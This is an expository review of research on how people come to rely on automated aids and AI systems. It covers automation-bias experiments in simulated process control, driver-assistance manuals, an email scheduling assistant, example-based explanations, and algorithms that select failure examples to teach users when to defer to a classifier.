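Participants in the skin-lesion experiment never learned which predictions were wrong, but people who supervise machinery usually find out about errors because an undetected fault soon causes trouble. Psychologists have compared operators who are only told that an automated aid can fail with operators who also see it fail in training. Others have studied how drivers respond to the limits described in a car's manual. Researchers in both settings recorded behaviour as well as opinions.

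Much of the work on operators concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of gathering and weighing the evidence oneself. This over-reliance can lead an operator to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

### Two missed alarms in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The researchers decided in advance when the aid would fail, so the results are about people, not any AI model.

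The students could also find faults without the aid, having practised this in a four-hour session. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and disappeared after ten seconds. The clicks recorded what each student had checked. Students also had two side tasks competing for their attention, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

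In a second session, the students learned to use the aid. The experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly on ten training faults. For the other half, it diagnosed eight correctly but raised no alarm for the other two. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had done. This feedback made the missed alarms failure examples by ensuring the students knew that a fault had occurred when the aid reported none.

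The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and the 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the procedure.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
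| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The figures for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The sample is tiny, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. By the second missed alarm, the students who had only received a warning had caught up, apparently because a single failure during the test had taught them what the others had learned in training. In a real plant, they would have learned it from a fault that went unnoticed until a reading was far out of range.

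Every student received the general warning, so the experiment shows what failure examples add to it, not whether the warning itself helped. The training also taught students only that an alarm might fail to sound, not which faults the aid tended to miss. The best they could do with that information was to watch the readings more closely throughout, and they did.

An operator who doubts the aid can check its diagnosis against the readings, whereas the user in the hundred-case example had only their own judgement to fall back on. Checking a correct diagnosis does less harm than overruling it, because the diagnosis is still correct afterwards and the operator loses mainly time and attention. Plant control is therefore a favourable setting for failure examples, and the results may not extend to people who cannot independently check an output, such as lay people judging moles. Even in the plant,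 the harm from general doubt is uncertain, because Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the extra checking harmed the side tasks or how often students rejected correct diagnoses.

### Missed alarms and false diagnoses

Training on missed alarms did not detectably change how students handled diagnoses. About three quarters carried out the wrong repair that the aid suggested for the 14th fault. Bahner and colleagues infer that the effect of a failure is specific to the function that failed. A student who has learned that the alarm may not sound will look for faults when there is no alarm, but will still trust the diagnosis that comes with one.

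The 14th fault is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By then the students in the warned-only group had seen two missed alarms during the test, so the comparison was between students who had seen two and students who had seen four. With 23 students, the difference between the groups also has a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points. The first nine faults give a better comparison, because only one group had seen the aid fail at that stage. Both groups checked about the same share of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

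Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the opposite pattern in 2006, according to the summary by Bahner and colleagues. Their aid gave some operators false diagnoses in training. Afterwards, those operators checked diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only been warned, but they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was on. The researchers noticed this lack of extra monitoring only in an exploratory analysis, and they ran the 2008 experiment partly to test it properly.

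In a later study, the pattern also appeared after a longer gap of a week between training and testing. Researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with a repair system that was fully reliable, prone to misdiagnosis or prone to missing faults. People who had trained with the system that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Trust also differed between the groups after training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

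This narrow learning may be reasonable. The students who trained on missed alarms had seen the aid diagnose eight out of eight faults correctly, so their experience gave them no reason to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to trust one function and not another. The opposite worry is that a single error makes people doubt everything, and there is some evidence for it. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust could spread between separate functions of a system.

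However, a developer who shows users one kind of failure may leave them unprepared for other kinds. Bahner and colleagues recommend training people on failures of every function. That is easy enough for an aid with two functions, but much harder for a system that can fail in many ways, some of which its developer hasn't yet discovered.

### One early false diagnosis

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied false diagnoses again with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the spacecraft simulation. In this version, the aid carried out the repair itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. All the students heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. Half of them then met a false diagnosis at the start of the session. If they accepted it, the alarm stayed on after the repair, so they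 could see that something was wrong.

The aid gave every student a false diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Of the 44 students who had not encountered a failure before, 9 accepted the false diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been if one student in each group had decided differently.

Nearly all the difference came from students who had used the aid only briefly. After 5 correct diagnoses, 6 of the 22 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with none of the 22 who had. After 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were 3 of 22 and 2 of 22. The effect of seeing a failure may have worn off with longer use, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

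The records of what students checked are more encouraging. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. This gap did not detectably narrow over two hours, and the students who checked more took no longer to decide. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The ratings alone would then have suggested that the failure no longer mattered, although the students were still checking more.

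Even without an earlier failure, only 20% of these students followed the false diagnosis, compared with 74% in the 2008 experiment. One likely reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how much of the repair the student had to do. Still, the difference is larger than any effect of the early failure, which suggests that competence at the underlying task may protect people from bad advice at least as well as failure examples do.

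### Prevention and reduction

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had also worked on the training experiments, and in 2008 he and his colleagues had called exposure to failures during training "an effective countermeasure".

The two statements are compatible if preventing the bias means eliminating it. Of the students who trained on missed alarms, 18% still overlooked each fault that came without an alarm. Two of the students who had encountered a false diagnosis early on accepted another within about two hours.

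The review also attributes such lapses partly to attention. It reports that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. In the 2010 experiment, for example, six of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all the readings, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A failure example can persuade someone that checking is worthwhile, but it cannot keep them alert through 20 checks that find nothing wrong.

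The experiments contradict the review's sentence if it means that training makes no difference. They support the more modest claim that experiencing a failure reduces over-reliance on the function that failed, at least over the next few hours. The evidence for longer periods comes mainly from drivers.

### What drivers remember of a description

The warnings in the spacecraft experiments were general. A car manual is usually more specific, because it lists situations that a driver-assistance system cannot handle. The driver reads about these failure patterns but does not necessarily see a failure.

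Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how such descriptions affect drivers over time in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment and its results.

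The researchers divided 51 drivers into three matched groups. One read a correct description of a cruise control system, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third read a description that added problems which never occurred. All the drivers then used the system on the same 56 km of simulated motorway, three times within six weeks.

During each drive, the drivers also worked on a visual side task. The researchers counted how often drivers completed it, reasoning that someone who expects trouble will spend less time on the task and more on the road. Drivers who had read the correct description did less of the side task in situations the system might not handle, while those who had read the idealised description began to do so only after they had met the problem once.

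The drivers relied on the system more appropriately, since they paid more attention in situations where it was likely to fail. They did so before seeing any failure, unlike most of the students in the spacecraft simulation who were only warned. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the content of the warnings probably explains part of the contrast. A driver who has read that the system struggles in a certain situation can recognise that situation, while an operator who knows only that an alarm may fail to sound can't tell when that is likely to happen.

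Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred gradually stopped expecting them. By the second drive they were already less cautious in the situations the warnings described. Forgetting these warnings did no harm because they were false.

Drivers seem to forget accurate warnings in the same way. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) tracked drivers on real roads. According to the thesis, 15 people with no experience of ACC read the owner's manual, then drove a car with the system ten times along the same route over two months. Their trust and understanding settled after about five drives, or three and a half hours. But limits they had read about and never encountered tended to disappear from their answers to a questionnaire about the system.

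The study had no comparison group, and on this point it measured beliefs, not behaviour. The drivers may also have been partly right, because ten drives without a certain problem are evidence that it is uncommon on that route. But users depend most on documentation for uncommon failures, which they have little chance to learn about in any other way. If they forget failures they do not encounter, documentation will be least effective for these. The thesis recommends periodically reminding drivers of a system's limits, for example on the car's display.

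None of these descriptions included a concrete failure, so it is unclear whether drivers would remember an example for longer. The spacecraft experiments don't show this either, because they followed students for only hours or, at most, a week.

### Trust after honest and dishonest descriptions

Developers may prefer an idealised description because they expect an honest one to put people off. In the cruise-control experiment, the idealised description raised trust only at first. Once drivers encountered the problems it had left out, their trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover. Drivers given the correct description encountered the same problems, but their trust rose steadily. The onboarding for pathologists included strange errors for the same reason, so that encountering them later would not damage trust.

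Drivers who had read about non-existent problems began with lower trust, but their trust also rose. The thesis concludes that too much information about problems does no lasting harm, and that more information is better in the long run. That conclusion depends on people using the system enough to find out that it works. Someone who tries a system once after reading an alarming description may never use it again.

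Driving doesn't always correct a misleading description either. In *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, researchers varied the branding and training materials for a system that automates part of the driving. They found that materials that stressed its capabilities and played down its limitations could make people overconfident. Most of the differences in people's expectations persisted after they had driven the car. A possible reason is that overconfident drivers don't learn about the system's limitations from a drive in which it doesn't fail.

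Drivers' beliefs about a system's limits may matter more than their trust in it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, examined how people reacted when the cruise control failed. Among people who already used such systems, reactions depended on their mental model of the system, while trust had no detectable effect.

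### Reading and practice before automated driving

Newer experiments concern cars that can do more of the driving. With partial automation, the driver must watch the road throughout, while with conditional automation, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car requests it.

*The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024) tested written descriptions of the limits of a system that offered both modes. Forty-five people drove for half an hour in a simulator. Beforehand, one group learned all the limits they would meet and all the conditions for switching the system on, while the other group learned only a third of each. The less informed drivers needed the whole drive to reach the understanding that the others had at the start. Complete information also improved how drivers relied on the system, but not how quickly or how well they took over, which suggests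 that knowing when a system will need help is a different skill from taking control of a moving car.

Practice may improve both. In *Is text-based user manual enough?*, Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) gave each of 30 people with little or no experience of automated driving a written guide, a video showing the system in particular situations, or an interactive guide for practising those situations. The groups did equally well on a test of basic facts, but the video group scored higher than the written-guide group on questions about how and when to use the system.

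In the simulator, the people who had practised took the controls fastest after an unexpected request and handled the takeover better. All three groups looked up equally quickly, so practice may have taught the movements rather than a better idea of when the automation fails. But the people who had practised also spent more time watching the road when the automation was unreliable, which is harder to explain by rehearsed movements. Each group had about ten people, so the result needs repeating.

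For a doctoral thesis, Feinauer turned the instructions for an automated car into a game and tested it on 65 people in a simulator. The game improved their mental models and reliance behaviour. In another experiment with 32 people, a tutorial during the first drive taught them as efficiently as instruction beforehand.

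## A scheduling assistant and a drawing recogniser: explaining errors with examples

Few people will study an email program before they use it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested introductions that people looked at for only 15 seconds on average. Their email program imitated Microsoft Outlook and had a scheduling assistant that highlighted likely meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar, with the date and time already filled in.

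An example of an error can affect people in several ways that are easy to confuse. It may help them understand why the error happened. It may lead them to forgive the error, meaning that they think no worse of the system and keep using it. Or it may help them predict the next error, which would help them decide which outputs to doubt. Someone can forgive an error without understanding it, or understand it and still be unable to predict the next one.

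### An assistant that was right half the time

Pretests showed that people expected the assistant to be about 75% accurate. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted it to fall short of that expectation, so they fixed its accuracy at 50% by choosing in advance which emails it would get wrong. The results therefore describe how people responded to the assistant rather than how well any particular model performs.

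One introduction showed a half-filled gauge and stated the 50% figure. Another let users adjust the assistant's sensitivity with a slider, from fewer detections with some missed requests to more detections with some false alarms. The third explained that the assistant examined each sentence separately and looked for phrases typical of meeting requests, and it included a table showing the assistant's decisions on four sentences. The assistant classified "Can we discuss in the morning?" as not a request, which the researchers say is arguably a mistake. The table did not mark this decision as a mistake, so the sentence worked as a failure example only for readers who noticed the error themselves.

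In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the 116 who passed an attention check. Those who saw the gauge, alone or with another introduction, expected the assistant to be right 68% of the time on average, compared with 79% for those who did not. The gauge brought expectations closer to the truth, but those who saw it still expected much better than the 50% accuracy they had just read about.

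Everyone who did not see the gauge saw the example sentences, in some cases with the slider. Before the introduction, this group had expected 74% accuracy, so its expectations rose by about 5 points after seeing a table meant partly to show that the assistant makes mistakes. Kocielnik and colleagues did not report a test of this rise, which could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that the examples made people more cautious. People may have thought that three sensible decisions out of four was a good record.

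The examples did make people feel better informed. Participants rated how well they understood how the assistant made decisions and what mistakes it was likely to make, and the two ratings together averaged 5.90 out of 7 with the examples and 5.44 without them. But participants were never asked to predict a mistake, so someone with a completely wrong idea of the assistant could have given the same ratings.

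### Missed requests and false alarms

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 400 new people and analysed data from 325 of them. Each person handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions made ten errors, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed requests.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
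| Other emails highlighted by mistake | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Users' estimate of accuracy after use | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance after use (out of 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Acceptance here is an average of five ratings, such as whether people would use the assistant, recommend it or find it annoying, not whether they accepted a particular output. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected false alarms to be less popular, as many software designers do, but found the opposite.

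They suggest that the effort of recovering from an error explains the result. A user can dismiss a mistaken highlight at a glance, but has to read carefully to find a missed request and then enter the meeting by hand. The balance would be different for a film recommender, where users notice a bad suggestion but not a good film the system failed to suggest.

This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also had different work to do. The counts in the table imply that 13 of the 20 emails contained a request in one version and 7 in the other. The wording of the accuracy question may have mattered too. Its scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meeting". Read literally, the scale measures the share of requests that the assistant found, which was 71% in the version with many false alarms and 38% in the other. Users who rated the version with many false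 alarms higher may simply have answered the question correctly.

The introductions helped only with the version that missed many requests. Among its users, those who had seen one of the three introductions gave an average acceptance rating of 5.23 after use, compared with 4.56 for those who had seen none. Average satisfaction was 4.43 and 3.86 respectively. The researchers argue that preparation matters when a system falls short of expectations, and users of the other version were not very disappointed. When they analysed each introduction separately, the slider clearly reduced the loss of acceptance and the gauge had a borderline effect. The examples had no detectable effect, but only about 24 people had seen them with this version, and the three introductions did not differ detectably from one another.

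The introductions made people more forgiving without improving their decisions. There was no difference in how accurately or quickly people handled the emails. Users of both versions could hardly have learned what to expect from the example table, because its only arguable error was a missed request, while most errors in one version were false alarms.

It is also unclear how tolerant users should have been of the assistant's errors. The version with many false alarms highlighted 71% of the emails that contained requests and 62% of those that did not, so a highlight was almost no evidence of a request. Still, people willing to use it were not necessarily mistaken, because a correct highlight saved them some typing and a wrong one caused little trouble.

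Other researchers recommend failure examples for the opposite purpose. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe a proposal to show people failures to lower their trust, on the grounds that people tend to expect too much of machines. They add that lower trust also makes people rely less on correct outputs.

### Typical drawings and lookalikes

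The email introductions prepared people for errors they had not yet seen, whereas Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, explained errors just after they happened. They showed explanations to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise objects that people draw.

Suppose a user draws a kettle and the network fails to recognise it. The user knows what the drawing was meant to be, so this is already a failure example. The researchers' "normative" explanation would add typical drawings of kettles from the network's training data, and their "comparative" explanation would add similar drawings of other objects, such as teapots and watering cans.

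After a failure, people who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and rated its ability more highly. Similar drawings of other objects did not always improve people's opinion of the system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the system's limitations and may have surprised people.

Users who see a row of neat kettle drawings may blame their own drawing for the error. Sometimes they will be right, but they would see the same row if the network had failed to recognise a perfectly good kettle. The teapot drawings are more informative about the error because they show what the network is liable to confuse with a kettle. They could therefore be the better guide to the system's next error, even though they did less for its reputation. The experiment did not test this, since it measured users' impressions and gave them no output to accept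 or reject.

Showing people similar cases can also make an error look less like an error. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in all, on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. People judged the network's wrong answers to be more correct when they saw examples from the training data alongside the misread digit. Misreading a 4 as a 9 is understandable if it looks like several genuine 9s, but a bank that makes this mistake could still credit a £400 cheque as £900.

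### Following or rejecting a leaf classifier

Examples can improve decisions when they help people check a model's output. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (2020), Yang, Huang and colleagues asked 33 staff members at an American research laboratory to identify leaves with help from a classifier. It was a linear support vector machine, a simple model even in 2020, with 71% accuracy on ten species. Participants saw a leaf and the suggested species, decided whether to follow the suggestion, and then learned whether it was right.

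In some rounds they also saw labelled leaves from the training data, some from the suggested species and some similar ones from other species. These displays combined the two kinds of example from the drawing game. Every participant worked both with and without the examples. Each round had 27 decisions, and the classifier was right on 20 of them.

With the examples, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. When the examples were photographs, people also rejected fewer correct ones, so the improvement was not just a general change in reliance. Participants who saw photographs made the right choice almost every time, whereas always following the classifier would have been right 74% of the time. Few other experiments on explanations have reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for instance, people saw explanations as text or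 bar charts. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

The leaf examples probably helped by giving people botanical knowledge. Most people cannot name a hazel leaf, but they can see whether a leaf looks more like examples of hazel or of other species, without knowing how the classifier works.

A second part of the experiment supports this reading. In half the rounds, Yang and colleagues replaced each photograph with a chart of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. People made much better decisions with the photographs, even though these also showed details the classifier had never used. If people had needed to understand the classifier, the charts should have helped at least as much. The comparison isn't decisive, because the charts did not name the measurements and were hard to read.

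Participants' sense of understanding a display was also a poor guide to how well they used it. They found a simple grid the easiest of the chart displays to understand, but they made better decisions when the same charts were arranged as a tree.

Participants learned the right answer after every decision, which rarely happens outside an experiment. They received this feedback whether or not they saw examples, so it cannot by itself explain the difference, but it may have helped them learn to use the displays. The classifier's low accuracy also left a lot of room for improvement.

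### When similar cases mislead

Results from other tasks are less consistent. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) examined how people used highlighted features and similar cases when judging tables of personal data and short texts. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), similar cases were the only explanations that improved overall performance. The models were again simple, with a random forest for the tables and a word-counting classifier for the texts.

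But in the 2024 comparison of explanation styles, people who saw examples followed more bad advice as well as more good advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also notes that explanations by example have often increased reliance on wrong predictions.

One reason may be that people find similar cases persuasive. In *Cases Are King*, a study of explanations that present a single past case, the similarity of that case to the new one affected how convincing people found the explanation and how much they trusted it. Relying on similarity helps if similar cases usually have the same answer. But a classifier often errs because a case resembles members of the wrong class, and an explanation that shows those members will then look convincing. The leaf displays partly avoided this problem by including similar leaves from other species, which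 gave people a reason to reject the suggestion as well as to follow it.

A display of similar cases can also include failure examples. If it shows the model's prediction and the true answer for each case, users will sometimes see that the model got a similar case wrong. That error is relevant to the decision at hand, so users do not have to remember it or work out where it applies, as they would with an error from a tutorial.

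### Predicting the next output

Spotting an error with labelled examples on the screen is a different skill from knowing in advance where the system will fail. Researchers can test the latter by asking people to predict the system's outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants guessed how a simulated AI would classify 20 cases and saw its answer after each guess. They then guessed on 20 more without seeing its answers. That experiment used heatmaps as explanations, but the same procedure would work with examples.

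*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers, 2021) compared explanations that stated a rule with ones that cited past situations in which the advice had been right or wrong. The rules seemed to help people identify which factor had decided the system's advice, but neither the rules nor the examples enabled them to predict what the system would do. The examples may have been a poor sample for learning a general pattern, since each was meant to explain a particular piece of advice. Other researchers have used algorithms to choose examples specifically for teaching people where a model fails.

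To predict that a system will be wrong, a person needs some idea of the right answer as well as the system's likely output. An explanation that makes the output easier to predict may not help them know the right answer.

The difference matters for a newer kind of explanation by example. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method estate agents use to value houses. The agent starts with the known price of a similar house and adjusts it for each difference. Suppose the similar house is worth $500,000, and the house for sale is 500 square feet larger and three miles farther from the city centre. If the extra space adds $10,000 and the extra distance takes off $15,000, the estimate is $495,000.

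Zhang and colleagues took these adjustments from the AI model by changing one attribute at a time and tracking the model's valuation at each step. People estimated more accurately with this display than with unadjusted examples or with adjustments that assumed straight-line trends, and they also gave narrower ranges of uncertainty.

The known price of a similar house is market evidence independent of the model, but the adjustments depend on the model and together bring the estimate close to its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. A user might still catch the error by noticing an implausible step, such as a price that falls as the house gets larger. Otherwise, the display could make a wrong valuation more convincing, and the user's narrower range of uncertainty would be unjustified.

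## Question answering: choosing which failures to teach

A developer who has tested a model on thousands of cases can show users only a handful of its failures. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem, looking for the few examples that would most improve users' decisions.

In this task, a user reads a passage and a question about it, then either answers the question or hands it to an AI without first seeing the AI's answer. People who saw a leaf and a suggested species could check whether the suggestion looked plausible, but here users have only their mental model of the AI to go on. Their decision is therefore a fairly pure test of whether they know where the AI fails, although most real systems show their output.

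### A model of the learner

To choose examples, the researchers need to predict how each one will change a user's decisions. They start with a prior rule, which is how the user decides before any teaching. A developer could find this rule by testing people, or could guess that people hand a question to the AI when they are unsure of the answer.

In the model, a taught example changes the user's rule only for similar cases. A user who has seen the AI fail on a question will answer similar questions themselves, and one who has seen it succeed where they would have failed will leave similar questions to the AI. A new case z counts as similar to the taught example zᵢ if K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ, where K measures similarity and γᵢ is a cut-off. The cases that pass this cut-off form the example's region. Where regions overlap, the user's decision is a vote among the examples, weighted by their similarity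 to the new case. Outside every region, the user uses their prior rule.

The model also assumes that lessons change only which questions users answer, not how well they answer them. This assumption fits experts better than the people in the leaf experiment, who probably learned some botany from the examples.

The idea that people decide by recalling similar cases comes from cognitive science. Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, had 21 people choose repeatedly between two virtual slot machines. Each play produced a "ticket" with a photograph of an everyday object. The researchers showed some of these photographs again, on average 39 plays later. People then became more likely to choose the machine they had played for that ticket if the play had won, and less likely if it had lost. A single remembered case can evidently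 sway a decision, even when many more recent ones are available.

But the slot-machine research provides little evidence about which cases people treat as similar. Bornstein and colleagues used a model that retrieved memories by how recent they were, but they call the rule people actually use an open question. The teaching method depends heavily on that rule.

### Which lesson removes the most errors

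The algorithm needs a set of cases with known answers that the AI was not trained on, and an estimate of how often users get each case wrong. It then works out whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right on each case. The most useful rule in the pathologists' onboarding came from a similar comparison, but the team had to notice the pattern themselves.

Suppose there are 50 questions on five topics, and one lesson is enough to teach a whole topic.

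| Topic | Questions | AI | User alone | What the user does before teaching | Errors removed by a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 20 | Right | Wrong | Hands over | 0 |
| History | 16 | Wrong | Right | Answers | 0 |
| Football | 8 | Wrong | Right | Hands over | 8 |
| Geography | 5 | Right | Wrong | Answers | 5 |
| Opera | 1 | Wrong | Right | Hands over | 1 |

Without any lessons, the user gets 14 answers wrong. Showing the user one football failure corrects eight of them, while showing an opera failure corrects only one. The AI fails most often on history, but a history failure corrects nothing because the user already answers those questions themselves. The best failure to show is therefore not necessarily a typical one. The geography lesson shows the AI succeeding where the user goes wrong, so it isn't a failure example.

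The algorithm is "greedy", meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. It calculates how many errors the modelled user would make after being taught each possible pairing of an example with a cut-off. It keeps the pair that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats the search for the next lesson. In the invented set, it would pick football first, reducing the errors from 14 to 6, and then geography, reducing them to 1. Teaching the AI's two most common failures, history and football, would instead leave 6 errors.

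The cut-off matters as much as the example. With a very strict cut-off, the lesson applies to almost no cases, while a loose one includes cases where the opposite decision is right. The researchers control this with α, the minimum share of cases in a region that must call for the same decision as the example. If α is 1, every case must.

For α = 1, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag prove a guarantee. If L is the user's total loss, such as the number of wrong answers, then

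L(chosen lessons) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best lessons) + (1/e) × L(no lessons).

Since 1/e is about 0.37, the greedy choice removes at least 63% of the errors that the best set of the same size would remove. In the invented set, the best two lessons remove 13 errors, so the greedy choice is guaranteed to remove at least 8.2, and in this case it removes all 13.

The proof works because, with α = 1, the modelled user makes the right decision on every case inside any region. Lessons therefore never contradict each other, and covering the same case twice adds nothing. If α is lower, a lesson can make some decisions wrong while correcting others, and the guarantee may fail. Finding an exact solution is probably impractical for large sets, since the researchers show that a more general version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance of it quickly.

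These results apply to the modelled user. A real person may start with a different rule or draw a region's boundary elsewhere, in which case the guarantee does not cover their decisions.

Some wrong assumptions about the learner do more damage than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyses a different modelled learner, who considers several possible rules and loses confidence in any that an example contradicts. If the teacher's estimates of the learner's initial confidence in each rule are off by at most 20% either way, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target. But if the teacher misjudges how much the learner takes from each example, in the worst case the learner is still wrong at least half the time. In practice, the teacher's main problem was misjudging when to stop. Devidze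 and colleagues suggest measuring the learner's progress during teaching. For failure examples, this could mean asking users to predict the AI's performance on new cases and adding lessons until they predict it well.

### From one example to a region

Each lesson in the question-answering method has four steps. The user first attempts the chosen question, then learns whether they and the AI got it right. Next, they read a description of the region, which gives some general features of its cases and two contrasting examples from either side of its boundary, one they should hand over to the AI and one they should answer themselves. Finally, they write a rule in their own words about when to rely on the AI.

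The user can learn much more from this than from a picture of hemlock labelled as wild carrot. The contrasting examples are particularly useful because they show where the lesson stops applying. Writing a rule makes the user commit to an interpretation and lets researchers see it.

### Twenty-five participants out of 50

The researchers tested the method with hard questions from HotpotQA, a 2018 collection based on Wikipedia articles. These questions require the reader to combine several facts. To give people a reason to use the AI, the researchers removed one relevant sentence from each passage. The passage still contained the answer, but people could not always work out which words were the answer.

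The researchers had planned to use a real model, SAE-large, which was among the best on this collection in 2020. An analysis of its mistakes found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Because the errors were simulated, the results concern how people learn from examples and don't describe the errors of any real model.

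The full 2021 version of the paper describes three groups of 50 crowdworkers. One group received the algorithm's lessons. A second received lessons based on LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced a model's output and can select examples to illustrate the model's behaviour. The third received no teaching but could see the AI's answers.

Because the researchers had decided where the AI would fail, they could check what participants had learned against its actual strengths and weaknesses. In the group given the algorithm's lessons, 25 of 50 participants identified these correctly, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25, and the true difference could plausibly be from a few percentage points to about 40.

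Participants who drew the right lessons performed better on the test questions than those who did not. But the taught group as a whole was no more accurate than the untaught group.

The abstract attributes the better performance to the lessons. This is plausible, since someone who knows which topics the AI gets wrong can avoid relying on it for those. But the people who worked out the pattern may just have been more attentive, as may the pathologists who remembered the rule from their onboarding. Only the comparison between whole groups avoids this problem, and it showed no gain.

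The comparison may have put the lessons at a disadvantage, though. The untaught group could see the answers and reject any that did not fit the passage, so the lessons had to make up for the missing answers. Matching the untaught group might therefore be a modest success. A fourth group with neither lessons nor answers would have shown how much the lessons contributed, and a fifth with both would have shown whether the lessons still help when people can see the answers, as they usually can.

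The advantage over LIME is also hard to attribute to the choice of examples. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag point out that earlier LIME-based teaching did not account for the user's own abilities and only displayed the examples. Their method differs in both respects, so the extra 11 people may have benefited from the contrasting cases and the description of the region rather than from better-chosen questions.

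### Other ways of choosing examples

In some experiments the choice of examples made little difference. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested tutorials on telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some used ten reviews picked at random, some used ten picked with LIME, and some repeated important words at intervals. People who took a tutorial did better than people who took none, but they were only about 60% accurate, and no type of tutorial was detectably better than another. These tutorials taught people how to do the task themselves, not when to rely on the AI. The main attraction of the greedy algorithm is that it accounts for what users already get right, and none of these selection methods did that.

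*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether examples chosen using a model of the learner help people predict an AI's answers. Participants predicted which of two labels ResNet-50, an image classifier with a 2015 design, would choose for each image. For each one, an algorithm chose four labelled training images that would lead the modelled learner to the classifier's answer. Compared with randomly chosen images, these helped people predict the classifier's correct answers but had no detectable effect on predictions of its wrong ones.

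People with no help predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its errors. They seem to have assumed that it would give the same answers they would. They were also more likely to expect it to be right on categories they knew well. These results complicate the assumption that users hand over questions they find difficult. Users who think the AI struggles with the same questions they do may see little point in handing those questions over, and an algorithm that assumes they will do so will choose the wrong mistakes to teach them.

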